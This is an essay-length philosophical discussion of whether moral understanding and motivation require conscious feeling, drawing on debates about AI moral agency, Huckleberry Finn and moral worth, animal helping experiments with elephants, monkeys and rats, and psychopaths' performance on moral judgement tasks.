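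Semler replies to Rodogno with Frank Jackson's story about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about the world but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether Mary learns anything when she first sees red. According to Semler, they assume she already had the concept of red. So it seems too strict to say that the blind woman lacks the concept. The blind woman can also learn that blue calms people, learn about the neural mechanisms involved, and perhaps guess that red suggests anger because of its association with fire and blood.

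The case of Mary only partly supports Semler. Many philosophers would say that Mary has one concept of red inside the room and acquires another when she leaves. That fits the distinction between two concepts of pain, but it doesn't settle which of them moral understanding requires. The blind woman's knowledge that blue is calming also comes from other people, like Ben's knowledge that Ruth acted wrongly. Hills's list suggests testing whether she can work out a new case, such as how people would feel in a turquoise waiting room. With enough psychology and neuroscience, she might predict this better than most sighted people. Rodogno could reply that she was only predicting a connection that others can see for themselves, but he could no longer name a conclusion about colour that she couldn't reach.

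Semler treats responsiveness to moral reasons similarly. An agent can learn that someone is in pain from her face, from a third person, or from the brain activity that accompanies pain. It can then count the pain as a reason and decide accordingly. Véliz objects that an agent responds to a reason only if it feels drawn to act on it. Semler thinks this confuses what usually happens in humans with what has to happen. People sometimes do the right thing without feeling drawn to it, and feelings can also mislead them. Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because they feel no fear or frustration.

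Véliz supports her view with examples of machines, but they don't isolate the effect of sentience. One example is an algorithm that identifies people whom expensive, low-quality colleges can recruit. It cannot wonder whether preying on them is right, but this could be because it has no feelings or because it has no concept of exploitation. Language models make it easier to separate these explanations. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) write in *Artificial Persons* that frontier models can pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, and that framing affects the models' judgements less than it affects those of typical human subjects. This doesn't prove that the models understand anything. But if they have these abilities without sentience, the college algorithm may have failed because of its narrow design rather than its lack of feelings.

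### From toothache to an octopus

Hills's six abilities consist of reasoning and applying moral concepts, and Semler sees no reason why either should require consciousness. Many people will still feel, much as Véliz does, that an agent must have suffered at least a little to understand what suffering means. Semler questions how a little suffering could help. Having been sad doesn't make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent her for thinking it did. People who have never been refugees can understand why it matters morally that someone is a refugee. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

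Semler also draws on Dror's work on oppression. Dror accepts that oppressed people usually know more about their oppression than others do, but argues that this is because they tend to have more relevant experience and motivation, not because others can't know it. The fact that someone was hurt, and perhaps how badly, matters more than exactly how it felt.

Semler admits that the people in her examples are all conscious, so the examples can't show that a being with no conscious experience could understand morality. She asks defenders of the consciousness requirement to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why having felt some pain would help an agent understand the rest of morality.

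Véliz could answer that someone who has never suffered anything worse than toothache still knows that a state can be bad to be in, apart from any damage it does. That person can apply this idea to refugees and octopuses without being able to imagine their experiences. On this view, a robot without feelings would know only that animals avoid certain states and that people call those states bad. Like Ben, it would have a true belief on someone else's authority, without grasping what made it true.

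This answer is plausible for cruelty but less so for broken promises. If Sam had been too distracted that week to mind missing the interview, Ruth would still have broken her word and deprived him of a chance at the job. The robot could explain this as well as anyone. It might therefore understand promises and fair shares but have only a second-hand grasp of what is wrong with torture. Even with torture, it is not clear what explanation the robot would be missing. A person who has felt pain has a better reason than the robot to believe that pain is bad, but if asked why it is bad, she can say little more than that it hurts, which the robot could also say.

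Some people never feel physical pain because of a rare inherited condition. If understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt it, these people cannot understand what is wrong with breaking someone's arm, which seems too harsh. Véliz could reply that they have learned enough about suffering from fear, grief and loneliness. That is probably true, but it would mean that an agent doesn't need experience of pain in particular.

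### Does Semler's reply beg the question?

Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it acted wrongly, can explain why, and may offer to compensate the victim. She finds it unclear why its inability to share the victim's feelings should stop people from holding it responsible. As an argument against Véliz, this begs the question, because Véliz denies that a zombie could know what it had done in the relevant sense, and Semler stipulates that it does. Semler also argues that a zombie would use concepts as human beings do because it is functionally identical to them. This follows only if having a concept depends entirely on function, which her opponents dispute.

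Véliz makes the same kind of mistake from the opposing side of the debate. She says that the shopping robot can't want to relieve the stranger's arms because it has no desires, and that a zombie's goals may not be its own because nothing moves it. Someone who defines desires by their effects will reply that something must move a zombie, since it gets up every morning and goes to work. Véliz also warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame. That risk is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about what an algorithm understands.

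Semler's argument about refugees and octopuses doesn't have this problem, because Véliz already accepts that people can understand suffering unlike their own. Véliz therefore has to say what a small amount of experience contributes. If she answers that experience teaches people that some states are bad to be in, the remaining disagreement is about whether an agent could learn this from others and still understand it. Semler allows that she may only have shifted the burden of proof to those who defend the consciousness requirement. Her opponents could reject that burden, since every being known to understand morality is conscious. But her argument does establish that the requirement needs a defence, and that pointing out how humans make moral decisions isn't one.

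### Caring without feeling

Even if the robot understands why pain is bad, it might have no motive to prevent it. Semler replies that people don't do everything for the sake of pleasant feelings. Most philosophers reject the theory that they do, and Kantians think people should follow the moral law whatever they feel. She concludes that moral motivation could exist without feelings.

But Véliz needs only the weaker claim that caring involves feeling, which someone can accept while rejecting that theory. A father who runs into the road to save his daughter isn't trying to relieve his own distress, but his distress may still be part of caring about her.

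Semler's more effective reply is that the robot could want other people to be well off, and might have fewer selfish desires than human beings do because it gets no enjoyment from satisfying them. Hume's principle that beliefs need the help of a passion doesn't rule this out unless every passion is a feeling. Hume described "calm" passions, which produce little emotion and which people recognise mainly by their effects. He did not say that a being with no emotions at all could have them, but his principle alone doesn't show that it couldn't.

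Critics might also object that Semler has weakened the idea of moral agency until her robot qualifies, and insist that only conscious intentional actions count. She replies that this could disqualify much of what people do without attention, such as braking for a child before they have time to think. The critics could avoid this result by requiring the agent, rather than the action, to be conscious. Semler also accepts that she won't convince those who, like Strawson, treat emotions as central to responsibility. Strawson thought that people resent ill will, and Véliz argues that a being without feelings cannot have ill will towards anyone.

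Semler argues in her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), that a lack of consciousness can disqualify a moral agent from some roles in the moral community. For example, a victim might object to a robot judge because it has never felt anger at an injustice. Semler thinks this could be a good objection, but that it would not show that the robot wasn't a moral agent.

### Understanding as drawing inferences

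Inferentialists offer a more general reason to think that understanding doesn't require feeling. They hold that grasping a concept means being able to draw the right inferences with it. Robert Brandom gives the example of a parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red. The parrot responds to the colour but lacks the concept, because it doesn't know that a red thing is coloured or that it isn't green. Someone who grasps the concept of a promise, by contrast, knows that Ruth had a reason to turn up and that Sam could have released her. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Simonelli (2026) as defending an inferentialist account on which AI systems could have conceptual understanding, or "sapience", without sentience.

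On this account, the parrot presumably experiences red without having the concept, while Rodogno's blind woman has at least much of the concept without the experience. Rodogno could still say that some inferences depend on feelings. For example, a person who concludes that she acted wrongly can also conclude that guilt would be appropriate. An agent that has never felt guilt can draw this conclusion too, but Rodogno would say that it doesn't understand the conclusion. An inferentialist would ask what else there is to understand if the agent also knows what guilt leads people to do, what makes it excessive and when an apology should relieve it.

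Applying the theory to language models raises another difficulty. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) treats the models as systems whose outputs don't describe the structure of the world. On its account, truth and meaning emerge only in the interaction between a model and those it converses with. If so, some of the meaning of a model's explanation of what Ruth did wrong would come from the reader, and it would be harder to credit the model alone with understanding.

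### Rawls's two moral powers

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether something must be sentient to count as a person in politics. The political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens are free and equal because they have two "moral powers". One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding, applying and acting from principles of justice. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, an idea of what makes a life worthwhile. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, although they don't think any current AI system has both.

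Rawls expected schools to teach every citizen to understand the principles, so he can't have meant a very profound understanding. Acting from the principles, and not merely in accordance with them, is more demanding. Rawls wanted to exclude citizens who would obey just laws only while it suited them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think such citizens are a problem because their obedience is fragile, not because they lack the right feelings. A system without feelings could therefore act from the principles if it kept to them even when it would benefit from breaking them. Testers could check this by putting the system through many simulated situations, which they cannot do with a human citizen.

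But reliability doesn't seem to be enough. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that software intercepting any rule-breaking action might be one substitute for human motives. Such a system would be like the chess program that filters out illegal moves without regarding them as mistakes. The two also suggest that researchers could examine a model's internal workings to find out whether the principles guide its decisions. If they do, that would be better evidence that the system was acting from those principles.

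Howells-Whitaker and Lazar illustrate the second power with an artist who is devoted to her work and doesn't care whether it makes her happy. Her conception of the good isn't about feelings, so they infer that a system without feelings could have one too. But the artist is conscious, like the woman who wants a marker, and her work may matter to her partly because of what she feels about it. They reply that if an agent can describe and revise its own aims, it would be paternalistic to tell it that nothing is really good for it. This reply assumes that there is somebody to patronise, which a critic would doubt.

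Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also have a political argument. Rawls wanted people with very different philosophies to be able to accept his conception of the person, so it cannot include a controversial theory of consciousness or desire. They endorse this argument but say that it would be "too cute by half" to rely on it alone. It also can't show that Véliz is wrong, because Rawls's conception is neutral about the nature of the mind. A society might have to grant a machine the standing of a citizen while its members still disagreed about whether the machine understood anything.

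If it did have that standing, people would owe it something. Semler allows that an unconscious moral agent might not be a moral patient. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, a system with both moral powers could make valid claims on other people, although these might be very different from a human's.

### Mindless or only unfeeling?

If Semler is right, an agent can have moral understanding without moral experience. It could explain what Ruth did wrong, recognise the same wrong in what Carl did, and act on that understanding without morality ever feeling like anything to it. Himma's argument that only conscious beings can be accountable would then depend more on feelings such as pride and shame, since this agent would know right from wrong.

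This argument gives Floridi and Sanders only limited support. Semler's robot has beliefs, desires, intentions and moral concepts, and lacks only experience, so it isn't mindless in their sense. She also keeps the demanding criteria that Floridi and Sanders drop, so the rescue dog and the mail filter are moral agents on their account but not on hers. She remarks that if a simpler, mindless kind of agency were enough for moral agency, consciousness wouldn't be required either, but she doesn't think it is enough.

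Semler's thesis distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" ones, whom others can hold responsible. An agent that was deontic but not responsible could do wrong without being to blame for it, which is closer to what Floridi wants. But it would have to do more than cause harm in a flexible way. A child who has begun to see why biting is unkind might already be a deontic agent, whereas a newborn who scratches her mother's face presumably is not. Semler judged in January 2025 that existing AI systems were far from having the capacities that either kind of agent needs, though newer systems may require revisiting that judgment.

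## Can an animal or a person act for moral reasons they do not grasp?

Semler's robot would understand morality without feeling anything. Other agents may be in nearly the opposite position, moved to help by someone's distress but unable to say what is bad about it. Kant's shopkeeper helps show what acting for a moral reason involves, because he doesn't do so. He charges fair prices only because they are good for business, though Kant never denied that charging them is right.

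In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly uses the shopkeeper to distinguish how desirable an action is from how much praise the person deserves for it. Two people may give the same sum to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other on her accountant's advice. The gifts are equally desirable, but the givers don't deserve the same praise. Likewise, a threshold function that measured overcharging would give the shopkeeper the same score as a rival who was honest on principle.

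The shopkeeper seems to do the right thing by accident, because what attracts him to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them right. Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive reliable, so that profit-seekers always deal fairly. The shopkeeper's honesty would still be accidental there, just as someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal reads a fine novel by accident. Arpaly concludes that people deserve praise for a right action when they do it for the reasons that make it right.

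Wanting to do the right thing is not enough to meet this condition. Arpaly describes Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is wrong only when the victim is a fellow Jew. He wants to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do right. Ron mistakes her being Jewish, which is irrelevant to why killing her is wrong, for a moral reason. Arpaly thinks people can also make the reverse mistake and act on a moral reason while taking it for something else.

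### Huck and his conscience

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. As he leaves, Jim calls out that Huck is the best friend he ever had, and the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says "He's white". He concludes that he is weak and has done wrong.

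Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, sees Huck's case as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. By sympathy he means fellow-feeling, such as pity or a reluctance to bring misfortune on someone, rather than a judgement about what one ought to do. He points out that Huck's conscience gives him arguments for turning Jim in, based on property and what he owes Miss Watson, but that Huck has no arguments for protecting Jim and simply loses his resolve.

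Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always win. If a sick child screams when his mother tries to hand him to the doctor, she may do wrong by giving in to her pity. Bennett also thinks Huck is mistaken to give up on morality afterwards and do whatever "come handiest at the time", because principles can guide people when their sympathies fail. But he wants people to check their principles against their sympathies, which never occurs to Huck. On Bennett's account, Heinrich Himmler felt a similar conflict and followed his bad morality over his sympathies.

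Arpaly thinks Huck's reluctance to turn Jim in may come from more than a soft heart. On the journey he keeps noticing how much Jim is like him, down to their shared superstitions. He never reflects on this, but he begins to treat Jim as a friend and even apologises to him, which would be unthinkable for someone who saw Jim as less than human. If Huck can't turn Jim in because he has come to see him as a person, he acts for the reason that makes helping Jim right, even though he believes helping is wrong. Arpaly contrasts this with an instinct like people's fondness for animals with big eyes, which would not give Huck a reason at all. A review of her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue* notes that she can praise Huck this way without first deciding which theory of moral evaluation is correct.

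Bennett is right that Huck never states a reason for protecting Jim, but one may still have moved him. Bennett remarks that promises to slaves probably don't count in Huck's morality, so Jim's words about the promise only make him feel sick. But the sickness still needs explaining. If Jim had shouted that it looked like rain, Huck would presumably have kept paddling. He was reacting to what Jim said about friendship and trust, which were good reasons not to betray him. The scene alone can't show whether Huck cared about Jim or only found the moment unbearable. If he was merely squeamish, he might have been content for someone else to capture Jim out of his sight.

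### Does Huck deserve any credit?

Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, argues that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it out of a concern to do right and knowledge that it is right. Huck doesn't know that he is doing right. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) tries to fit him into Kant's account by crediting him with an implicit commitment to the principle of humanity, Kant's rule that people must treat one another as ends. Since Huck also believes that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, this commitment would have to be very implicit. It may be much the same as what Arpaly calls seeing Jim as a person.

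Arpaly's later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways* argues that philosophers must choose between two kinds of good motive: wanting to do right as such, and caring about the things that make actions right, such as other people's well-being. If wanting to do right is enough to earn esteem, it can't also earn blame, so people who do wrong while honestly believing they are doing right have an excuse. But if moral ignorance excuses people, it should work like ignorance of facts, which can remove credit as well as blame. Eve is not to blame if she gives Sasha poison thinking it is vitamins, and she deserves no credit if she gives him vitamins thinking they are poison. By the same reasoning, Huck deserves no credit for an act he believes is wrong. Anyone who wants to give him credit must therefore deny that people are excused when they honestly believe they are doing right.

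This dispute is about whether Huck deserves esteem for what he did. Sliwa could accept that Jim's humanity moved Huck and still deny that Huck's action had moral worth. But even if Huck acts for a reason he doesn't recognise, it doesn't follow that an animal could. Huck has moral concepts and can question his motives. He does so at length, and nearly betrays Jim as a result.

### An elephant's compassion

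In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) summarises the argument of his book *Can Animals Be Moral?* He begins with Eleanor, the matriarch of a family of elephants, who is dying and can't stand. Grace, a younger elephant from another family, helps her up and gently pushes her to make her walk, but she falls again. Grace cries out, tries to lift her once more, and stays beside her for an hour as night falls. Rowlands argues that nothing in the idea of a moral motive rules out Grace having had one, though he doesn't claim to know what moved her.

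He defines a moral subject as a being that is "at least sometimes, motivated to act by moral considerations". He uses "moral agent" more strictly than Floridi does, for a being that is responsible for its motives and actions. He thinks animals are moral patients and may be moral subjects, but that calling them agents would imply they deserve blame. Courts once tried and executed animals, and he assumes few people want to resume the practice.

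To show that having a motive differs from being responsible for it, Rowlands imagines that his wife has secretly hypnotised him so that whenever she says "Rosebud", he has an irresistible desire to mop the floor. The desire explains his mopping, but he deserves no credit for it.

Grace's motive would be an emotion, and Rowlands thinks an emotion can have a moral content that the animal feeling it cannot put into a thought. Suppose Smith is indignant because Jones snubbed him. His indignation is mistaken if she didn't snub him, and misplaced if she did but he deserved it. It is neither only if Jones was wrong to snub him, whether or not Smith can think so. Similarly, compassion for Eleanor would be misplaced if there were nothing bad about her suffering. Grace could feel that compassion without any of the six abilities on Hills's list.

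### The demand for control

Rowlands says that almost all philosophers have considered this impossible, and he traces their view to an argument about control. A moral motive is one that its owner ought to act on or ought to resist. But it makes no sense to say that someone ought to resist a motive if she can't, and she can't unless she can step back and examine it. According to this argument, Grace can't do that, so she doesn't control her motives and they are not moral ones.

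Rowlands describes a man called Mishkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Mishkin hates to see people suffer and enjoys seeing them happy, and he acts on these feelings, but he is incapable of asking whether they are appropriate or whether his actions are right. Marlow, an excellent moral judge, considers the same situations independently and concludes that Mishkin feels and does what he should. So there are good moral reasons for what Mishkin does, even if he can't think of them. To rule out luck, Rowlands supposes that unconscious processes in Mishkin's mind reliably register these reasons and produce the right feelings. He then finds it unreasonable to deny that Mishkin has moral motives, since the only remaining difference between the two men is that Marlow is aware of his reasons.

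Rowlands considers several ways this awareness might matter. Marlow consciously experiences moral deliberation, but a person can feel in control without being in control. Rowlands compares Mishkin to an imaginary person who has no visual experience but can use his eyes to avoid obstacles and catch a baseball, reporting only a hunch that something was there. It would be odd to say this person can't see.

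Marlow can also think about his motives and decide whether to act on them. But his judgments of them may depend on influences he barely notices. If he became a prison guard, for instance, he might start to approve of motives that would have appalled him before. So if Mishkin lacks control over his motives, Marlow likewise lacks control over his opinions about his own. Rowlands thinks philosophers have treated the step from having motives to thinking about them as a kind of magic.

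Finally, Marlow can explain himself to others. Some philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein and Wilfrid Sellars hold that only those who take part in the practice of giving reasons can have reasons, because thoughts get their content from such practices. Rowlands replies that this is circular, because a practice consists of actions, and the content of the intention behind an action determines which action it is.

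Rowlands's argument about reflecting on motives shows only that reflection doesn't guarantee control over them. This is less than he needs, because control comes in degrees. A man who knows that hunger makes him irritable can leave an angry email unsent until after lunch. Something caused him to think of this, but he still has more control over his temper than someone who never notices the effect of hunger. If reflection gave people no control at all, Rowlands would also need another explanation of why adult humans are responsible for their actions and elephants are not.

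Rowlands is more convincing when he separates motives from responsibility. A mother who couldn't stop herself from jumping into a river after her son would still be jumping for his sake. Her lack of control might affect how much credit she deserves, but it wouldn't change her motive.

### Korsgaard's reply

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) argues that biologists who look for the beginnings of morality in animal altruism overlook "normative self-government", the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. This capacity concerns the form of a motive rather than its content. In a passage that Rowlands quotes, she says that an animal acting on instinct is aware of something as frightening or desirable, while a rational animal is also aware that it fears or desires the thing, so it can ask whether it should act on the feeling. She locates the essence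 of morality in this ability and its proper use rather than in altruism, so evidence of kindness between animals would not alone change her mind.

Bennett's example of the frightened child helps to show why the ability to examine one's motives matters. The mother can ask whether her pity is a good guide and then let the doctor examine the child. If she had only pity, she would keep hold of the child. Rowlands can agree, since he accepts that this ability probably widens the range of moral reasons one can have. But he can also point to Huck, whose sympathy guided him better than his reflections did.

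Korsgaard could answer that Huck reflected badly, but that his ability to reflect would have made betraying Jim a moral failure. If Grace had walked past Eleanor, it would be strange to say she had failed to do what she ought. Rowlands could say that Grace still had a reason to help, because Marlow would have approved of her helping. But Marlow's approval can't oblige an elephant who has no way of considering it. Korsgaard therefore better explains why nobody can demand compassion from Grace.

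Her compassion, if she had any, could still have moral content. The four-year-old who shared her lunch probably can't examine her motives either, yet people readily call her kind. This describes what moved her but doesn't imply that she had a duty to share. Rowlands seems right that some motives are moral in this sense before their owner can question them.

### Monkeys that went hungry

Whether any animal has such motives is a question for experiments. In one of the best known, published in 1964, Jules Masserman and his colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling one of two chains, depending on the colour of a flashing light. The Doctor Weighs In's *Who Is The Fairest Of Them All?* describes how the experimenters then placed a second monkey in view behind a one-way mirror and connected one chain so that pulling it also gave this monkey a powerful electric shock. Most of the monkeys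 avoided giving the shock.

According to SHIPS Education's *The Evolution of Morality*, one monkey went without food for twelve days rather than shock another monkey. Monkeys that had been shocked themselves were more likely to go hungry. The monkeys were no more likely to spare those of higher rank, which makes it less likely that they were trying to avoid retaliation or win favour.

The monkeys might have disliked watching another monkey in pain the way people dislike the sound of a dentist's drill. If so, they were protecting themselves from an unpleasant sight, with no concern for the other monkey. The effect of earlier shocks fits either explanation. A monkey that has felt a shock may have a better idea of what the other is going through, as Véliz would expect, or the sight may simply revive its own fear. It would help to know whether the monkeys would have blocked their view and gone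 on eating if they could.

### Rats that opened the door

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats*, gave rats a chance to end another rat's distress. As UChicago News' *Helping your fellow rat* describes it, they put two cagemates in an arena, one free and the other shut in a tube whose door a rat could nudge open from the outside. After several sessions the free rats learned to open the door quickly. All the females and about three-quarters of the males did so, according to Discover's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*.

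Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that the rats did not open tubes that were empty or contained an object, so the rats weren't just playing with doors. They freed their cagemates even when the apparatus kept the two apart afterwards. When a second tube contained chocolate, they opened both and usually shared the chocolate.

Other researchers suspected that the rats wanted company. Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, first taught rats to open the door and recorded how quickly they did so when the tube was empty or held food. The rats later opened the door sooner and more often when the tube held a cagemate than when it was empty. This confirms that a trapped cagemate gives rats some motive to open the door, but a rat that only wanted company would behave the same way.

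*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* reports a newer experiment that tested more directly whether rats free a trapped rat for its company, by releasing the trapped rat into a separate space. About half the rats still became helpers, compared with roughly 70% in the original test. The drop may mean that the prospect of company motivates some rats, although comparing rates across experiments is risky. Company can't explain why half the rats helped without it, unless they expected contact that never came.

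*Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice*, published in 2019, offers a rival explanation besides company, attributing similar behaviour in mice to their interest in the restraining device. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice*, another recent study, warns that door-opening alone can't distinguish concern for a cagemate from attachment to it, anxiety about its distress or a wish to stop its distress signals. Some of the genetically altered mice in this study opened the door and then attacked or ignored the cagemate. The study therefore recommends testing separately whether an animal recognises distress, and watching how it treats the other animal after freeing it.

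Comforting behaviour provides a different kind of evidence. While studying something else, Blumenthal, Kietzman and colleagues (2025) noticed mice grooming distressed strangers (*Stranger-directed consolation-like behavior in mice in a test of social decision making*). Researchers had often assumed that rodents console only animals they know. Attachment is a poor explanation for grooming a stranger, but the groomer might be calming itself.

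### Finding out what an animal wants

We can tell little about an animal's motive from the good it does. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* gives the example of the cleaner fish, which eats parasites and dead tissue off the bodies of larger fish. The larger fish benefit, but the cleaner is feeding itself, much as Kant's shopkeeper deals honestly to make a living.

An observer who wants to find out more has to change the circumstances so that the possible motives lead to different behaviour. The shopkeeper's motive would show if he could overcharge a tourist without anyone finding out. A rat's motive might show if it had a second door, leading to a comfortable place where it couldn't hear or smell its cagemate. If it left by that door, it probably wanted to escape an unpleasant situation. If it freed the cagemate first, and did so again when this meant losing food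 and gaining no company, concern for the cagemate would become the better explanation. The same method would help with the rescue dog, which might be searching for the sake of the game or for the sake of the person.

Even then, the rat's own distress might be part of its motive. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors* treats anxiety about a cagemate's distress, and the motivation to end it, as components of empathy rather than alternatives to it. This seems reasonable if the anxiety is about the cagemate. A man who can't bear his neighbour's screams may break down her door to help her or turn up his radio to drown them out. Both would relieve his distress, but only helping her would show that he was distressed for her.

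Experiments in which rats free their cagemates can support Rowlands's claim that animals have moral motives, but they don't test for the ability Korsgaard has in mind. A rat that gave up a lot to free its cagemate might be very concerned about the other rat without ever thinking that it ought to help.

### Why a thermostat is different

Rowlands ends up with three conditions for having moral reasons, and a hospital thermostat comes surprisingly close to meeting them. The agent must be sensitive to features that make a situation good or bad, it must respond in ways that an ideal judge like Marlow would endorse, and a reliable mechanism must produce those responses. The thermostat detects cold that would harm the patients, Marlow would approve of it turning on the heating, and it works reliably.

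However, Rowlands is describing the sensitivity of Mishkin's emotions, and a thermostat has none. Emotions matter more here than his list of conditions suggests. Mishkin is unaware of the processes that produce his compassion, but he consciously feels it, and it is directed at the people he helps. If Grace felt compassion, it was directed at Eleanor, which would explain why Grace stayed after failing to lift her.

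A simple thermostat heats an empty ward just as it heats a full one, because it responds to the temperature and not to the patients. An engineer could add a sensor that detects shivering, and the device would then track the patients' discomfort more closely, but their comfort would still be the engineer's aim. If Rowlands is right about animals, a rat that frees its cagemate may have the other rat's relief as its own aim.

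A thermostat can be useful or faulty, but an animal with the emotions Rowlands describes could be kind, or even malicious, since his list includes malice, jealousy and resentment. People could judge its motives morally without holding it responsible for them. Floridi needs an example of moral evaluation without responsibility, and this may be a better one than his rescue dog, but it depends on the mental states he wants to leave out.

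Rowlands's argument doesn't show that only animals can be moral subjects. His examples all involve conscious feelings, whereas Semler thinks an agent could want others to be well off without feeling anything. If she is right, a machine that wanted this would have more in common with Grace than with the thermostat.

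## What do psychopaths show about moral knowledge without moral feeling?

If Grace the elephant felt compassion, Eleanor's distress moved her even though she could not have said what was bad about it. Some people with psychopathy seem to show the reverse, since they can say that robbing a pensioner is wrong and then rob one without appearing to mind. If they understand what they are saying, people can have moral understanding without moral feeling, and Semler has better evidence than an imagined robot. If they are only repeating what others say, they are more like Ben, who relies on his grandmother's verdicts, and their case supports the view that understanding depends on feeling.

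### Who counts as a psychopath?

Most research on offenders measures psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. As Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* explains, an assessor gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items, and the usual threshold for psychopathy is 25 or 30 points out of 40. The items include charm, lying and impulsiveness as well as lack of remorse and empathy. Most of the items fall into four facets, which Song, Jones and colleagues use in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*. The affective facet, which concerns emotion, has only four items. Someone could in principle score 0 on all four and still reach 32, so a high total doesn't guarantee that a person lacks moral feeling.

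Philosophers usually have an idealized psychopath in mind. In *Psychopaths and Symmetry*, Talbert (2021) stipulates a generally rational agent who can never see another person's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Nobody knows how many people in the studies fit this description.

### If the teacher allowed it

Psychologists first used the moral/conventional task to test children. The experimenter describes a misdeed, such as talking in class or pulling another child's hair, and asks whether it would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it. The experimenter also asks how serious the misdeed is and why it is wrong. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, notes that children as young as three reliably say that permission makes talking acceptable but not hair-pulling. In the standard interpretation, children who say hair-pulling is wrong even if the teacher allows it understand that it is wrong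 because it hurts.

The psychologist James Blair expected psychopaths to have trouble telling moral rules from other rules. In *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* (2003), he explains that people normally learn to avoid hurting others because seeing a victim's distress is unpleasant and so works as a punishment. Someone who isn't troubled by that distress would miss this lesson. He might learn that hitting is against the rules, but only in the way he learns that parking on a double yellow line is.

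Blair's 1995 study compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all in secure hospitals. The other offenders distinguished moral from conventional misdeeds, but the psychopaths did not. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when they explained why something was wrong. Blair's theory predicts that psychopaths will see every rule as a convention and so say that permission makes hitting acceptable. They made the opposite mistake, tending to say that talking in class would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it.

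Blair suggested that the men condemned everything because they wanted to seem reformed, which might get them released sooner. That is plausible, but if he is right, their answers were not a reliable guide to what they thought. Levy mentions another interpretation, that psychopaths regard all rules as moral rules. The experiment could not show which explanation was right, because each group had ten men and the men had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

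### A test that offenders could not pass by condemning everything

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the motive to exaggerate. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison, and told them that exactly half of the listed misdeeds would be wrong even if no rule prohibited them. Suppose a list has four moral misdeeds and four conventional ones. A prisoner who labels all eight as moral misdeeds gets four right, as he would on average by guessing. Once he knows that only four are moral misdeeds, he has to choose which four, and his choices show whether he can tell them apart.

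Prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they performed on the task, but their IQ and some facets of the psychopathy checklist did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

Levy objects that the new format changed the question. Blair asked what the men themselves thought was wrong regardless of the rules. Levy thinks the forced choice instead tested whether prisoners could predict what most people think, which an anthropologist can do for a community whose morality she rejects. Telling the prisoners how many acts belonged in each category also gave them a clue, and Levy reports that intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in their answers. Higher scores on the affective facet did predict worse performance, which fits Blair's theory.

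The objection weakens the conclusion that psychopaths have normal moral knowledge, but it doesn't show that they lack it. A person who sincerely believes that hair-pulling is wrong would sort the list the same way as someone who only knows what others believe. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that separated people's own beliefs from their knowledge of others' beliefs by asking some participants what they found acceptable and others what society would accept. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect both participants' own standards and their grasp of society's. But the participants were American online workers, and few of them probably resembled the men in Blair's study.

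The task is also a doubtful test of moral knowledge. Levy points out that pinching someone causes pain but is less serious than blocking the entrance to a motorway at rush hour. Boxers give each other permission to punch, though the rule against punching people is plainly moral. Someone who believes that acts are wrong because God forbids them makes all of morality depend on an authority, but may still understand very well what is wrong with cruelty. A fuller test, based on Hills's six abilities, could include questions such as why an act is wrong and whether the same reason applies in an unfamiliar case. Blair's psychopaths answered at least the first of these questions differently from the other men.

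### Small differences

Other tests of moral judgement have found only small differences. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Their main analysis left out the moral/conventional task and covered sacrificial dilemmas and tests of moral reasoning. In the dilemmas, people decide whether to harm one person to save several. In the reasoning tests, they rank reasons for and against an act such as stealing a drug to save a dying wife. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasoning tests. Squaring these figures shows that psychopathy accounted for about 2.6% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and 1% in the reasoning tests.

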